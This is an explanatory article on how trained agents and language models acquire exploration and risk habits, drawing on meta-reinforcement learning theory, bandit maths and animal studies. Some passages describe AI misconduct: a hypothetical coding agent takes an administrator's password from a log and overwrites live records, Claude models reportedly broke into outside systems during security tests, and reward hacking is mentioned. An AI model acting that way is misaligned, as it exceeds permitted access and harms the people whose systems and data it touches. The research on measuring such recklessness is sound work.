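# How learned exploration habits form in adaptive agents, and when they become reckless

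## What a learned exploration disposition is

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, takes an action and observes what follows. Its exploration disposition is its stable tendency, across many different tasks, to try unfamiliar options or to leave them alone. Programmers have often set this tendency by hand, for instance by having the agent pick a random action one time in ten. In many current agents, it instead forms during training, from whatever earned reward in the training environments, and the agent carries it into situations that those environments never contained. Biologists study similar traits in animals, using terms that only partly overlap with those of computer science. Boldness is a consistent readiness to take risks, especially around predators, and neophobia is the avoidance of things because they are new.

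### Reinforcement learning and the bandit problem

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, so that the agent collects more reward. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which experience comes in episodes. Each episode starts from some initial state and runs for a fixed number of steps, and then a new one begins. Training aims at a high expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later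 rewards count.

The bandit problem is the simplest case in which exploration matters. A player faces a row of slot machines with different payout rates and has a limited number of pulls. Suppose the player knows that machine A pays one coin on 60 per cent of pulls and knows nothing about machine B, so that every payout rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. B's expected payout is half a coin per pull, so A is better if only one pull is left. With four pulls left, starting on B is better, worth 2.43 coins on average against 2.40 for staying on A, because a win gives the player a reason to keep playing B, and after a loss the player can go back to A. Exploration means taking an action partly for what it will reveal, as the player does by starting on B.

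### Two loops of learning

An agent that trains in a single maze learns the way through that maze. If it trains on many mazes, a memorised route is useless in the next one, so it does better to learn a method for searching mazes. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this contrast to introduce meta-learning, in which one learning process shapes another. The outer loop, meta-training, changes the agent's weights slowly over many tasks. The inner loop, in-context adaptation, happens within one task without changing the weights. The agent acts differently at step 50 than at step 1 because it has 49 steps of history in memory.

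A network can keep learning while its weights are frozen. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of a coin whose bias changed from one sequence to the next. The ideal estimate of the chance of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which starts at 1/2 and reaches 4/5 after three heads in a row. The network's memory states settled into nearly the pattern this formula requires, while its weights stayed the same from one toss to the next.

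Beck and colleagues call all of an agent's time in one task a lifetime, which may include several episodes. Their example is a robot chef. Each kitchen has its own layout, so the robot trains on many kitchens to learn how to explore a new one. Meta-training scores the robot on the sum of its episode returns over a lifetime, averaged over tasks, and the designer may leave the first K episodes out of the sum. Every burnt dinner lowers the score when K = 0, but when K = 3 the robot can ruin the first three dinners without penalty. Beck and colleagues note that such an unscored period leaves room for more risk-taking.

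When the robot takes its first step in a new kitchen, it has no experience of that kitchen, so any boldness it shows must come from the outer loop. Training can therefore fix a disposition even in an agent that keeps learning. Under ideal conditions, the result approaches Bayes-optimal behaviour, which gives the best possible average performance over the training tasks.

### Why language models resemble this

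Large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, have the components of both loops, although nobody designed them with two loops in mind. Developers now train them by reinforcement learning on large collections of environments, which changes their weights. Within a task, the model works from its context, a running record of its instructions, its actions and their results, and it can change its approach as that record grows.

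Ortega and colleagues explain why this can happen without anyone intending it. During training, the network is never shown which task is producing its observations. It can do better only by inferring the task from the history, so training favours networks that make this inference. They also argue that meta-learning can arise from one unbroken stream of data, because an agent with finite memory must keep returning to some memory state, and the stretches between returns act like separate training tasks. That argument concerns prediction by an idealised finite machine, which is very different from a frontier model. But their warning that it is hard to control what an agent learns when meta-learning arises unplanned seems to apply more widely.

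The resemblance is only partial, though. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer samples a batch of separate attempts at a task, and no attempt can draw on another. Agents trained this way often learn a fixed policy and adapt poorly afterwards, according to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method links up to three attempts. After a failure, the model writes a reflection that stays in its context. The rewards of later attempts also count towards the credit for earlier ones, so a failed attempt can still earn credit if it helps the model succeed later. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reviews studies in which language models without such targeted training often explored inconsistently, even in bandit problems.

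The inner loop can still exist when attempts are separate. One attempt at a long software task may involve hundreds of actions, including plenty of trial and error. Ordinary training can also reward adaptation within an attempt if early discoveries in the task help later on.

### Four tendencies that look alike

People call an agent exploratory or bold for at least four different reasons:

- It seeks information, choosing actions for what they reveal.
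- It accepts variable payoffs, taking a wide spread of outcomes where a sure thing was on offer.
- It approaches novelty, going towards things because it has not met them before.
- It persists with a task even though going on may do harm.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a company's damaged database. It reads every log and runs thirty harmless queries before changing anything. It prefers a slow repair that always works to a quick one that works half the time, and it uses only tools it has used before. When the repair requires a permission it lacks, the agent copies an administrator's password from a log file and continues, overwriting live customer records. This agent seeks information and avoids variable payoffs and novelty, so a test of its willingness to gamble would have rated it cautious, even though it is very willing to persist despite harm.

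The tendencies are also separable in people. An adult can be drawn to new things and averse to unknown payoffs in the same game. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, had 122 people aged 8 to 27 look for coins that cartoon creatures had hidden. In each round after the first, two hiding places were familiar and one was new. Every creature had its own favourite spots, so the payoffs of all three were equally uncertain at the start of a round. When two options had similar expected value, participants took the more novel one 58.7 per cent of the time and the more uncertain one 46.2 per cent. The liking for novelty barely changed with age, but the dislike of uncertainty grew. Children chose the more uncertain option on 52.7 per cent of such trials and adults on 41.9 per cent.

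Novelty can also drive exploration when there is no uncertainty about the next step. *Novelty is not surprise*, another study of human choices, describes exploration toward rarely visited places even when the person is certain how to reach them. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, propose that people have one motive to learn about the unknown, because it may hold new rewards, and an opposing motive to avoid it, because it may be dangerous.

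Animal research suggests that these things shouldn't be lumped together. In *How not to measure boldness*, Carter, Marshall and colleagues gave 57 wild baboons two common tests of boldness, an unfamiliar food and a stuffed puff adder. A baboon's response to the snake did not predict its response to the food, and the baboons that showed the most alarm at the snake also inspected it the longest. The study suggests that the snake test measured anxiety. Since two standard tests can give different results within one species, calling a trained agent "bold" means little without naming the test.

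An agent's exploration disposition should be judged by its behaviour, because its stated intentions can be a poor guide. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of the reasoning traces they wrote before acting. The strength of the stated intention had zero correlation with how rare or new the chosen options were, and only a weak correlation with how much unexplored space they covered.

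### Risk, ambiguity, ruin and recklessness

Risk here means variation in outcomes whose odds are known. The review *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* stresses that foraging researchers use the word for variance in reward, not danger from predators. They test an animal's response to risk by offering it two options with the same average reward. In *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, one coloured key always gave a bird two food pellets, while the other gave one pellet with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3, which also averages two. A bird that prefers the fixed key is risk-averse, one that prefers the variable key is risk-seeking, and one with no preference is risk-neutral.

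The same two-option test would work on a language model, but Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, used tasks closer to real use. Six models flew a simulated drone, sorted hospital patients by urgency and allocated investments. In each task, the model first rated how dangerous the situation was, then picked an action on a scale from cautious to aggressive. This distinguishes a model that misjudges danger from one that recognizes it but still acts aggressively. The test therefore measures caution in response to perceived danger, which is broader than a starling's response to variance.

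For five of the six models, the ranking from most cautious to most aggressive held across all three tasks, which is some of the better evidence that language models have dispositions at all. But the sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, so the drone ranking of all six models agreed only weakly with the other rankings. This suggests that stable risk attitudes are common among models but not guaranteed in any particular one. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models differ both in their usual level of risk-taking and in how far it shifts under pressure, a difference that a single score can hide.

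Ambiguity is uncertainty about the odds themselves. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces the distinction between ambiguity and known odds back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, and credits Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961 with suggesting that people dislike ambiguity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models the classic two-urn test, offering a prize for drawing a red ball from either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or one with 50 balls in an unstated mix. Aversion to ambiguity is measured by how often a model chooses the urn with the known mix. Most of the models tested chose it nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Ellsberg's urns are a textbook problem, however, so some of this may be recall rather than an attitude that would show up elsewhere.

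Animals cannot read a description of an urn, so experimenters have to build the ambiguity into the setting. In *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*, Shahidi, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) let four macaques search a grid of 81 to 108 piles of woodchips, 21 of which hid food, with no cue to show which ones. The record of searched piles shows how each animal balanced getting food against gaining information. After finding food, the monkeys tended to try a nearer pile next, but they went on exploring the rest of the grid.

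Ruin is a loss that cannot be undone and that ends all later gains. Unlike attitudes to risk and ambiguity, which are traits of the agent, ruin is a property of the situation. In machine experiments, researchers can count how often the agent enters a state from which it can earn no further reward; in animals, the plainest measure is death. Repetition makes ruin different from an ordinary bad outcome. If each action carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, only about 37 per cent of agents survive a hundred actions. Training on average return gives no special weight to the spread of returns, and Ortega and colleagues warn that it produces strategies insensitive to risk.

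Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined recklessness in September 2026 as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task", after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its researchers measured this by editing the record of a real run to make the danger plainer, restarting a model from a point in that record, and checking whether the model still went ahead. They also built an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that believes the harm in such tests is simulated may act differently when the harm is real.

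No standard animal test measures recklessness that endangers others. The nearest are tests of boldness, such as presenting baboons with a snake, where the danger is to the animal itself. A software agent that recklessly deletes a stranger's records usually loses nothing. It can be reckless without being risk-seeking in the foraging sense, because its own payoff may not vary.

### The comparison with evolution

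The two nested loops of meta-learning resemble evolution and individual development in biology. Selection acts on inherited tendencies over generations, and each animal then learns within its own life, starting from the tendencies it inherited. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) draw this parallel in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*. It is useful because biologists have data on which surroundings favour bold animals and which favour timid ones, and an agent's training environments are its surroundings. But the parallel fails in several ways.

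A gradient update estimates which small change in each weight would raise the reward, then moves all the weights that way at once. Natural selection uses no such estimate and instead requires a population of differing individuals, some of which leave more offspring than others. Reinforcement learning usually aims at one best policy, and Govoni and colleagues object that its users report only the best or average run and treat the variation between runs as noise. So where biology predicts a lasting mix of bold and timid individuals, a developer may ship a single model whose copies all share the same disposition.

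Developers also choose the reward. Nobody chose reproductive success as the measure for animals, but developers write an agent's scoring rule and can get it wrong. The agent may then learn reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing what the developers intended. Beck and colleagues observe that meta-learning moves human effort from writing learning algorithms to building training environments. Developers therefore have control over dispositions that field biologists lack, and they are responsible for the result.

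Animals and trained agents differ most in what follows a fatal mistake. A bird caught by an owl has no more offspring and learns nothing from the encounter. An agent that fails an episode loses some reward, and then the environment restarts. In the linked attempts of Jiang and colleagues, the agent even returns to the same starting state with its notes on the failure. Part of the difference is the size of the penalty. Evolution continues after one animal dies, much as training continues after one failed episode, and a designer can make the penalty for failure outweigh a great many successes. Selection penalizes death automatically because dead animals do not breed, whereas in training someone has to decide to add the penalty and set its size.

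## How training tasks set the amount of exploration

When the worst result of trying something unfamiliar is a wasted step, how much an agent should explore depends on how often unfamiliar things turn out well and how much time remains to use a discovery. The agent first estimates both from its training tasks.

### How maximising total reward produces a prior

Meta-training searches for the policy π with the highest value of

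J(π) = Σ P(θ) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | θ, π]

where θ is a task, P(θ) is how often that task comes up in training, the sum runs over all tasks, and T is the lifetime in steps. Since the agent sees only its history and never θ, the policy cannot treat two tasks differently if both have produced the same history so far. The best it can do is to choose the action with the highest average payoff across all the tasks that might have produced this history, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

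Bayes' rule gives the right weights. They start at P(θ), the prior, and each observation raises the weight of the tasks under which it was likely and lowers the weight of the others. The updated weights are the posterior. A policy that always picks the best action under the posterior, looking ahead to the end of the lifetime, is Bayes-optimal, and no policy achieves a higher J.

Ortega and colleagues explain that a network can learn to follow Bayes' rule from its training data, even when nothing in its training mentions the rule. Suppose that half the training tasks contain a machine that pays out on 80 per cent of pulls, and the other half contain one that pays out on 20 per cent. Among the episodes that begin with a win, 80 per cent have the better machine, so the next pull pays out 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. This is also the Bayesian prediction, so a network that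 only learns what usually follows an opening win will match it without calculating a posterior.

Training on reward extends this from predictions to actions. The value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[r + max Q(h′, a′)]

where h′ is the history one step later and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Information has value in this formula because h′ includes whatever the action revealed, and a better-informed agent can choose a better a′. Nobody has to add a bonus for curiosity.

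The argument assumes that the network has enough memory to keep the relevant facts about its history, that its memory starts each task in the same state, and that training reaches the best policy. When these conditions hold, the agent's "prior" is a record of what the training tasks were like. If a developer builds many environments in which an unfamiliar tool is useful, training will tend to produce an agent that tries unfamiliar tools, even if the developer never thought about boldness.

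### A worked example

An agent chooses between two options at each of T steps. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option always gives 1 in a fraction p of tasks and always gives 0 in the rest, so trying it once reveals which kind of task it is.

An agent that never tries the unknown option earns 0.5T. An agent that tries it on the first step earns T if the option is good. If the option is bad, the agent earns nothing on that step and then 0.5 on each of the remaining T − 1 steps. Trying is worthwhile when

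pT + (1 − p) × 0.5(T − 1) > 0.5T

which simplifies to p > 1/(T + 1). A failed try costs 0.5 once, whereas a successful one gains 0.5 on every step of the lifetime. The threshold is therefore 0.5 for a single step, 0.1 for 9 steps and 0.01 for 99 steps.

With a lifetime of 99 steps, the agent should try an option that fails in 98 tasks out of 100. Doing so maximises average reward and requires no preference for risk, although someone watching a few of those tasks might call the agent foolhardy. An agent with one step left would refuse the option while maximising the same average reward. A developer who lengthens training tasks from 9 steps to 99 cuts the threshold for trying an option to a tenth of its old value without changing the reward. These results depend on a failed try losing only half a coin. A small chance that a failed try would end the lifetime would change the answer completely.

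The training method also affects exploration. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to imitate, in each task, an expert who already knows that task becomes a Thompson sampler rather than a Bayes-optimal agent. A Thompson sampler draws one possible task at random, in proportion to its current plausibility, and acts as if that task were the real one. In the example, it tries the unknown option with probability p on each step, whatever the lifetime. With p = 0.02 and 99 steps, it has about an 86 per cent chance of trying the option, but it might first do so on the last step, too late to use what it learns.

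### How closely trained networks match the ideal

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 small tasks with known Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as coin tosses. The other four were bandits with two machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes.

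The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. In the bandit tasks, the comparison used total reward rather than individual choices, because different policies can be equally good. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. When the researchers replaced the network's memory with a window of recent steps, performance fell sharply if the window was short, as expected from the theory.

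Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal structure of trained networks and ideal agents using simulation, an idea from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns the other machine's memory states into its own and preserves the outputs. The researchers trained a small extra network to find such a translation, then checked whether the translated states led to the same predictions and actions. Translating from the trained networks to the ideal agents worked well, but the reverse translation sometimes gave the wrong outputs, probably because the trained networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same counts, so an ideal agent ends in the same memory state after both. A trained network may end in two different states, because its training doesn't penalise it for storing the order.

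Part of this structural evidence is weak because, in the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well, apparently because a large random network retains nearly all of its input. The agreement in outputs is more persuasive. The tasks are also unusually simple, since the comparison requires an exact solution. In a harder task, the network may lack the capacity for the best policy, or training may stop before reaching it.

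In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found clear departures from the Bayesian ideal. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the best machine in a bandit from a record of past pulls. In theory, such a model should become a Thompson sampler. In the simplest bandits, its choices should then depend only on how many times each machine was pulled and its total reward. The researchers altered the records while keeping both fixed, for instance by sorting the pulls from lowest reward to highest, and the models' choices shifted systematically. A network redesigned to ignore order still responded to other changes that should have made no difference. Yet in one type of bandit, a variant of the model earned almost as much reward as real Thompson sampling.

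Each of those tests used 5,000 environments, enough to detect very small deviations, so the results show that deviations exist but reveal little about their size. The models also learned from labelled answers rather than reward, so the result does not directly contradict Mikulik and colleagues. But it is a reason to treat the prior as a description of how a trained agent behaves on familiar tasks rather than as something inside the agent, and good scores alone can't show that an agent weighs evidence properly.

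### When the best habit is not to learn

In the worked example, one try gave the agent all the evidence it needed. Evidence is usually noisier, and gathering enough of it sometimes takes too long to be worthwhile. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when this happens in a bandit with two machines. The safe machine always pays 0. The uncertain machine has an average payoff μ, which stays fixed for a lifetime of T pulls. Each lifetime is a new task, with μ drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with standard deviation σ_p, so the uncertain machine is usually worse than the safe one but occasionally better. Its individual payoffs scatter around μ with standard deviation σ_l. A large σ_p means that tasks differ a lot, and a large σ_l means that an agent needs many pulls to work out which task it is in.

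Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that tries the uncertain machine n times and then commits to whichever machine looks better. The best n is the one that maximises

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n pulls. The −n is the price of exploring, because each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The rest is the reward from the remaining T − n pulls, which depends on μ only if the estimate comes out positive and the agent stays with the uncertain machine.

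In the simplest case, a single pull reveals μ exactly. With 100 pulls and σ_p = 1, the uncertain machine is better in about 16 per cent of tasks, and one exploratory pull raises the average total by about 7. With σ_p = 0.5, the uncertain machine is better in only about 2 per cent of tasks, and usually not by much. The same exploratory pull then lowers the average total by about 0.6, and would raise it only if the lifetime were nearly 240 pulls or longer. Noisier payoffs make exploring even less worthwhile.

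The best policy switches abruptly from learning to a fixed habit. Near the boundary, expected return has two separate peaks, one for an agent that explores properly and one for an agent that never explores, and the switch occurs when the peak for exploring falls below the other. This can happen because tasks are so alike that the uncertain machine is hardly ever better. It can also happen when tasks differ greatly and adapting would be very valuable, but the agent can't learn fast enough to benefit. A longer lifetime makes learning worthwhile over a wider range of conditions.

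Lange and Sprekeler then trained networks with memory on many combinations of σ_p, σ_l and lifetime. They tested each network on tasks in which the uncertain machine always averaged −1, so every pull of it counted as exploration. As the theory predicted, the networks split into learning and non-learning groups, and the boundary between them moved with the lifetime. A network from the non-learning group always chose the safe machine, even when the uncertain one was better.

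Close to the boundary, chance affected whether a network learned to explore. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, under conditions where exploring was slightly the better policy. Some explored, and others never tried the uncertain machine. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Two developers could therefore use the same tasks and training method and still produce agents with opposite dispositions if those tasks lay near such a boundary.

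A second experiment used a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11 places along the far edges. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to the start, so it could exploit a discovery repeatedly. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked to the small reward every time. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. If too few steps remained to reach a distant reward they had already found, the agents went to the small one instead.

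These habits did not carry over to lifetimes of different lengths. When Lange and Sprekeler gave agents more or less time than in training, the return per step fell more the larger the difference. An agent trained on 10-step lifetimes never had a reason to look for the large reward, so it does not look for it when given 100 steps. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues coped with 30 steps after training on 20, but that was probably an easier test, because an agent in a two-machine bandit has usually done most of its exploring by step 20.

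Lange and Sprekeler point out that developers want a real robot to adapt quickly, partly to avoid physical damage, so they have reason to train it for a short lifetime. But they note that a short lifetime also favours fixed habits that explore too little to find the best solution.

### Exploration without a bonus

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested whether an agent would learn to explore without built-in random actions or extra reward for visiting new places. Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to require three things: tasks that repeat, so that information stays useful; a memory to hold that information; and training that credits an early action for rewards in later episodes.

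The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action. They tested it on a bandit with three machines and on Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Each task lasted a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it. They then weakened or removed each ingredient. The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player who already knows the task gets 1.

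| Set-up | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full version: 30 episodes per task on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 episodes per task on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 episode per task on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.41 |

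As expected, the agents did about as well as random play when tasks hardly ever repeated, since anything they learned was soon out of date. The same happened, also as expected, when the memory was too small to hold earlier episodes. In Frozen Lake this happened at a larger memory size, because each episode takes up more of the memory.

In the last row, the agent got no credit for later episodes, so training gave it no incentive to give up immediate reward for information it could use later. Surprisingly, it still performed about as well in the bandit as before. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was doing something close to Thompson sampling by accident. Its value estimates vary erratically with the exact contents of its context, as if it were drawing at random from the range of plausible payoffs. An agent that picks the highest of these estimates will sometimes pick an uncertain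 option, but less often as evidence accumulates. The model's choices did start out close to random and become more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

A simpler effect may explain part of the result. If every payout rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, one loss lowers a machine's expected payout from 1/2 to 1/3, so an untried machine at 1/2 looks better. An agent that maximises only its next reward will therefore switch machines after such a loss and gather information without aiming to. This should work less well in Frozen Lake, where useful discoveries take several deliberate steps in a row, and the score there did fall by more than a third.

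The study's title also slightly overstates the result. The training data came from agents acting at random, so the network had plenty of examples of exploration to learn from. The results show that an agent can explore without a special bonus, but not that an agent learning from its own choices would discover that exploring is worthwhile.

### When training never discovers that exploring pays

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes tasks in which an agent doesn't learn that exploring is worthwhile. Exploring helps only if the agent then makes good use of what it finds, and an agent at the start of training can't do that yet. In the worked example with 9 steps and p = 0.2, a competent agent averages 5.0 if it tries the unknown option and 4.5 if it doesn't. A beginner that tries the option and then chooses at random for the other eight steps averages only 3.0. Training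 therefore pushes the beginner away from the unknown option, and once it stops trying the option, it never gets the practice that would have made trying worthwhile.

Norman and Clune produced this failure in a bandit with 100 pulls. One machine always paid 0.5, while the others averaged 0, though some paid more than the safe one. Norman and Clune trained five agents with RL², a standard meta-training method. Four of them only ever pulled the safe machine and so earned exactly 50, and the average across all five was 56. Thompson sampling, which requires no meta-training, earned 123. When they cut the safe machine's payoff to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up a sure reward, agents trained with RL² explored and did well, earning more than agents had when the safe machine paid 0.5.

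Their remedy, called First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy is credited for the reward in its own episode, while the explore policy is credited only when its episodes improve the exploit policy's later results. After training, a search finds how many exploratory episodes to run before switching to the exploit policy. First-Explore earned 128 in the bandit. In a more complex maze, 70 per cent of the reward locations carried a penalty, and the agent couldn't tell which by looking. First-Explore averaged 0.47 in this maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. Two of the three standard methods produced agents that spun on the spot and earned exactly 0.

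Under this remedy, the explore policy is not penalised for its own losses, much like the robot chef with three unscored dinners. Norman and Clune warn that a real kitchen robot trained this way might endanger people while experimenting, even if the reward penalised the harm. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explore policy's training.

The failure of the standard methods also makes it harder to tell why an agent is cautious. Exploring may have been a bad idea in its training tasks, or training may have got stuck before the agent became competent. In the second case, a better method could make the next version bold without any change to the tasks.

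### When deployment differs from training

An agent that adapts only through its context keeps the prior and the expected lifetime it learned in training. In the worked example, an agent trained with 99 steps and p = 0.02 learns to try the unknown option. If it gets only 9 steps in deployment, it averages 4.1, but would have got 4.5 by leaving the option alone. The opposite mistake can lose more. An agent trained with 9 steps and p = 0.05 learns to leave the unknown option alone. If half of the unknown options in deployment are good, it still gets 4.5, but would have averaged 6.5 by trying them.

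Neither agent corrects itself. The cautious one never tries the option, so it never sees evidence that its prior is wrong. The bold one regularly sees such evidence but starts each new task with the same weights and an empty history, so it repeats the mistake.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by starting with a wrong prior. For Thompson sampling over H steps, the expected loss is at most 2H²εB. Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong prior and the true one give to any event, and B is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of the best and worst options. If average payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 over 10 steps and at most 20 over 100. The researchers also constructed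 cases in which the loss does grow with the square of H. In very long tasks, a wrong prior eventually stops mattering if it gave the truth at least some probability, because the agent gathers enough evidence to correct it.

This limit is reassuring about small errors in short tasks, but it covers only reward, not behaviour. In the worked example, a Bayes-optimal agent switches from never trying the unknown option to always trying it as p crosses 1/(T + 1). The two policies earn almost the same reward near that point, so a developer who watched only the average reward would hardly notice the switch. The limit also grows in proportion to B, so it isn't very reassuring when an option could be disastrous.

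Evidence is of limited help to an agent when its training contained nothing like the new task. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats the training distribution as the agent's prior and applies its theoretical predictions only to environments that this distribution covers. In other environments, the agent's behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Experiments on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, have given mixed results. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was nearly perfect on variations of single skills and matched standard meta-training on 45 training tasks, but it failed to generalise to the five held-out tasks. How well it adapted also depended on how the researchers ran it. When they hid targets in places that earlier exploration had reached, the agent kept improving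 well beyond the training horizon under one way of running it, but stayed near chance under two others. Poor transfer is not inevitable, because a different memory-based method, *METTA* (2026), did much better on unfamiliar kinds of Meta-World task, beating other methods by up to about 40 per cent in success rate.

However, success rates don't measure how boldly an agent acts when it can't do the task. In an unfamiliar task, an agent could lose its skill but keep its readiness to try things, which would be more dangerous than losing both.

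## How learning rules produce caution or risk-seeking

An agent that maximises its average total reward is neutral to risk, because only the average counts. It is also neutral to ambiguity, because it treats the odds it learned from its training tasks the same way as known odds, such as those of a die. Yet agents can become cautious or risk-seeking, either because a designer changed the experience they learned from or as a side effect of how they learn.

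### What a departure from neutrality looks like

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, compare possible attitudes using boxes of ten coloured marbles. The agent picks a box and draws one marble, which pays +1 if green, −1 if red and 0 if white. A box with seven green marbles and three red ones pays 0.4 on average, so a neutral agent prefers it to a box of white marbles. A risk-sensitive agent values a box at

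average payoff + β × variance

where β is negative for a risk-averse agent and positive for a risk-seeking one. The variance of the green and red box is 0.84. At β = −1 its value is therefore 0.4 − 0.84 = −0.44, and the agent takes the white marbles.

If the box also contains blue marbles with an unknown payoff, the agent can't apply the formula until it assumes some odds. An ambiguity-averse agent considers several sets of odds and values the box by the worst of them. This differs from making one pessimistic estimate. In Ellsberg's two-urn test, many people prefer the urn with the known mix whether red or black wins. No single guess about the other urn explains both choices, because an urn with fewer red balls has more black ones.

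Some economists consider ambiguity aversion irrational because a person could always settle on some odds and act on them. Others reply that acting confidently on made-up odds isn't sensible. With enough evidence, the dispute matters little in practice, because the different sets of odds converge and only ordinary risk remains.

### Changing the odds during training

Grau-Moya and colleagues left the reward alone and changed what happened after each action. Their procedure for training an attitude to risk repeats these steps:

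1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The simulator draws several possible next states, using the true odds.
3. The agent's current value estimate V gives each of these states a score.
4. The simulator picks one of them, with probability proportional to e^(βV), and the agent learns from it as usual.

With β = 0, all the candidates are equally likely and training is ordinary. A negative β makes worse outcomes more likely than they should be, and a positive β does the same for better outcomes. For the box with seven green marbles and three red ones, β = −1 cuts the chance of green from 70 per cent to about 24 per cent, if the simulator draws enough candidates. The average reward from the box is then −0.52, close to the −0.44 in the formula above. A box of white marbles still gives 0, because all its outcomes are equally good. The agent therefore learns to expect less reward from variable options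 than their contents suggest.

In the experiments, agents chose between two urns whose contents they could see. During training, one urn held marbles of a single colour and the other a random mix. Agents then chose between an urn of white marbles and every possible mix of red, green and white. At β = −1, they chose the white urn most of the time. Raising β made them more willing to gamble, especially on urns with very variable payoffs. At β = 0 they were nearly risk-neutral. The remaining bias may come from randomness in training or from this learning method's tendency to overestimate values.

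The same attitudes appeared when agents had 20 steps and could learn an urn's contents only by drawing from it. Agents with β at or below 0 always began with the single-colour urn. This is a sensible way to explore, because one draw reveals all of its contents.

An agent trained this way still maximises average reward, but under altered odds. Its caution is correct for those odds, and it persists when the odds return to normal. The method also requires a simulator that can sample several possible futures from the same moment, which a live website or a physical robot can't do.

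### Learning what unfamiliar things are worth

Before Grau-Moya and colleagues could train an agent's attitude to ambiguity, they had to give it a way to detect unfamiliar situations. They separately trained 20 networks, each with different random starting weights, on urns with red, green and white marbles. The networks learned to value these urns in nearly the same way, but their estimates differed when a new colour appeared because they had learned nothing about it.

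The researchers then froze the 20 networks and trained another network, the top policy, to make the choices. In the urn tasks, it received only the average and spread of the 20 estimates, not the urn's contents. Its training urns also contained blue marbles, which were new to the frozen networks. The reward for a blue marble was −1, 0, +1 or +2, depending on the run.

At test time, the researchers replaced blue with yellow, a colour that no part of the agent had been trained on. The 20 estimates disagreed more when an urn contained more yellow marbles. Agents that had lost reward on blue marbles avoided yellow ones, and agents that had gained from blue sought them out. The top policy had learned what outcome usually followed disagreement, and it applied this to yellow.

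Another experiment used a grid with 20 scattered marbles, where the agent could see two squares in each direction. Agents with good experience of blue marbles picked up more of the unfamiliar grey ones, while still collecting green marbles and avoiding red ones. Agents with bad experience of blue marbles avoided the grey ones. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because they had more obstacles to walk around.

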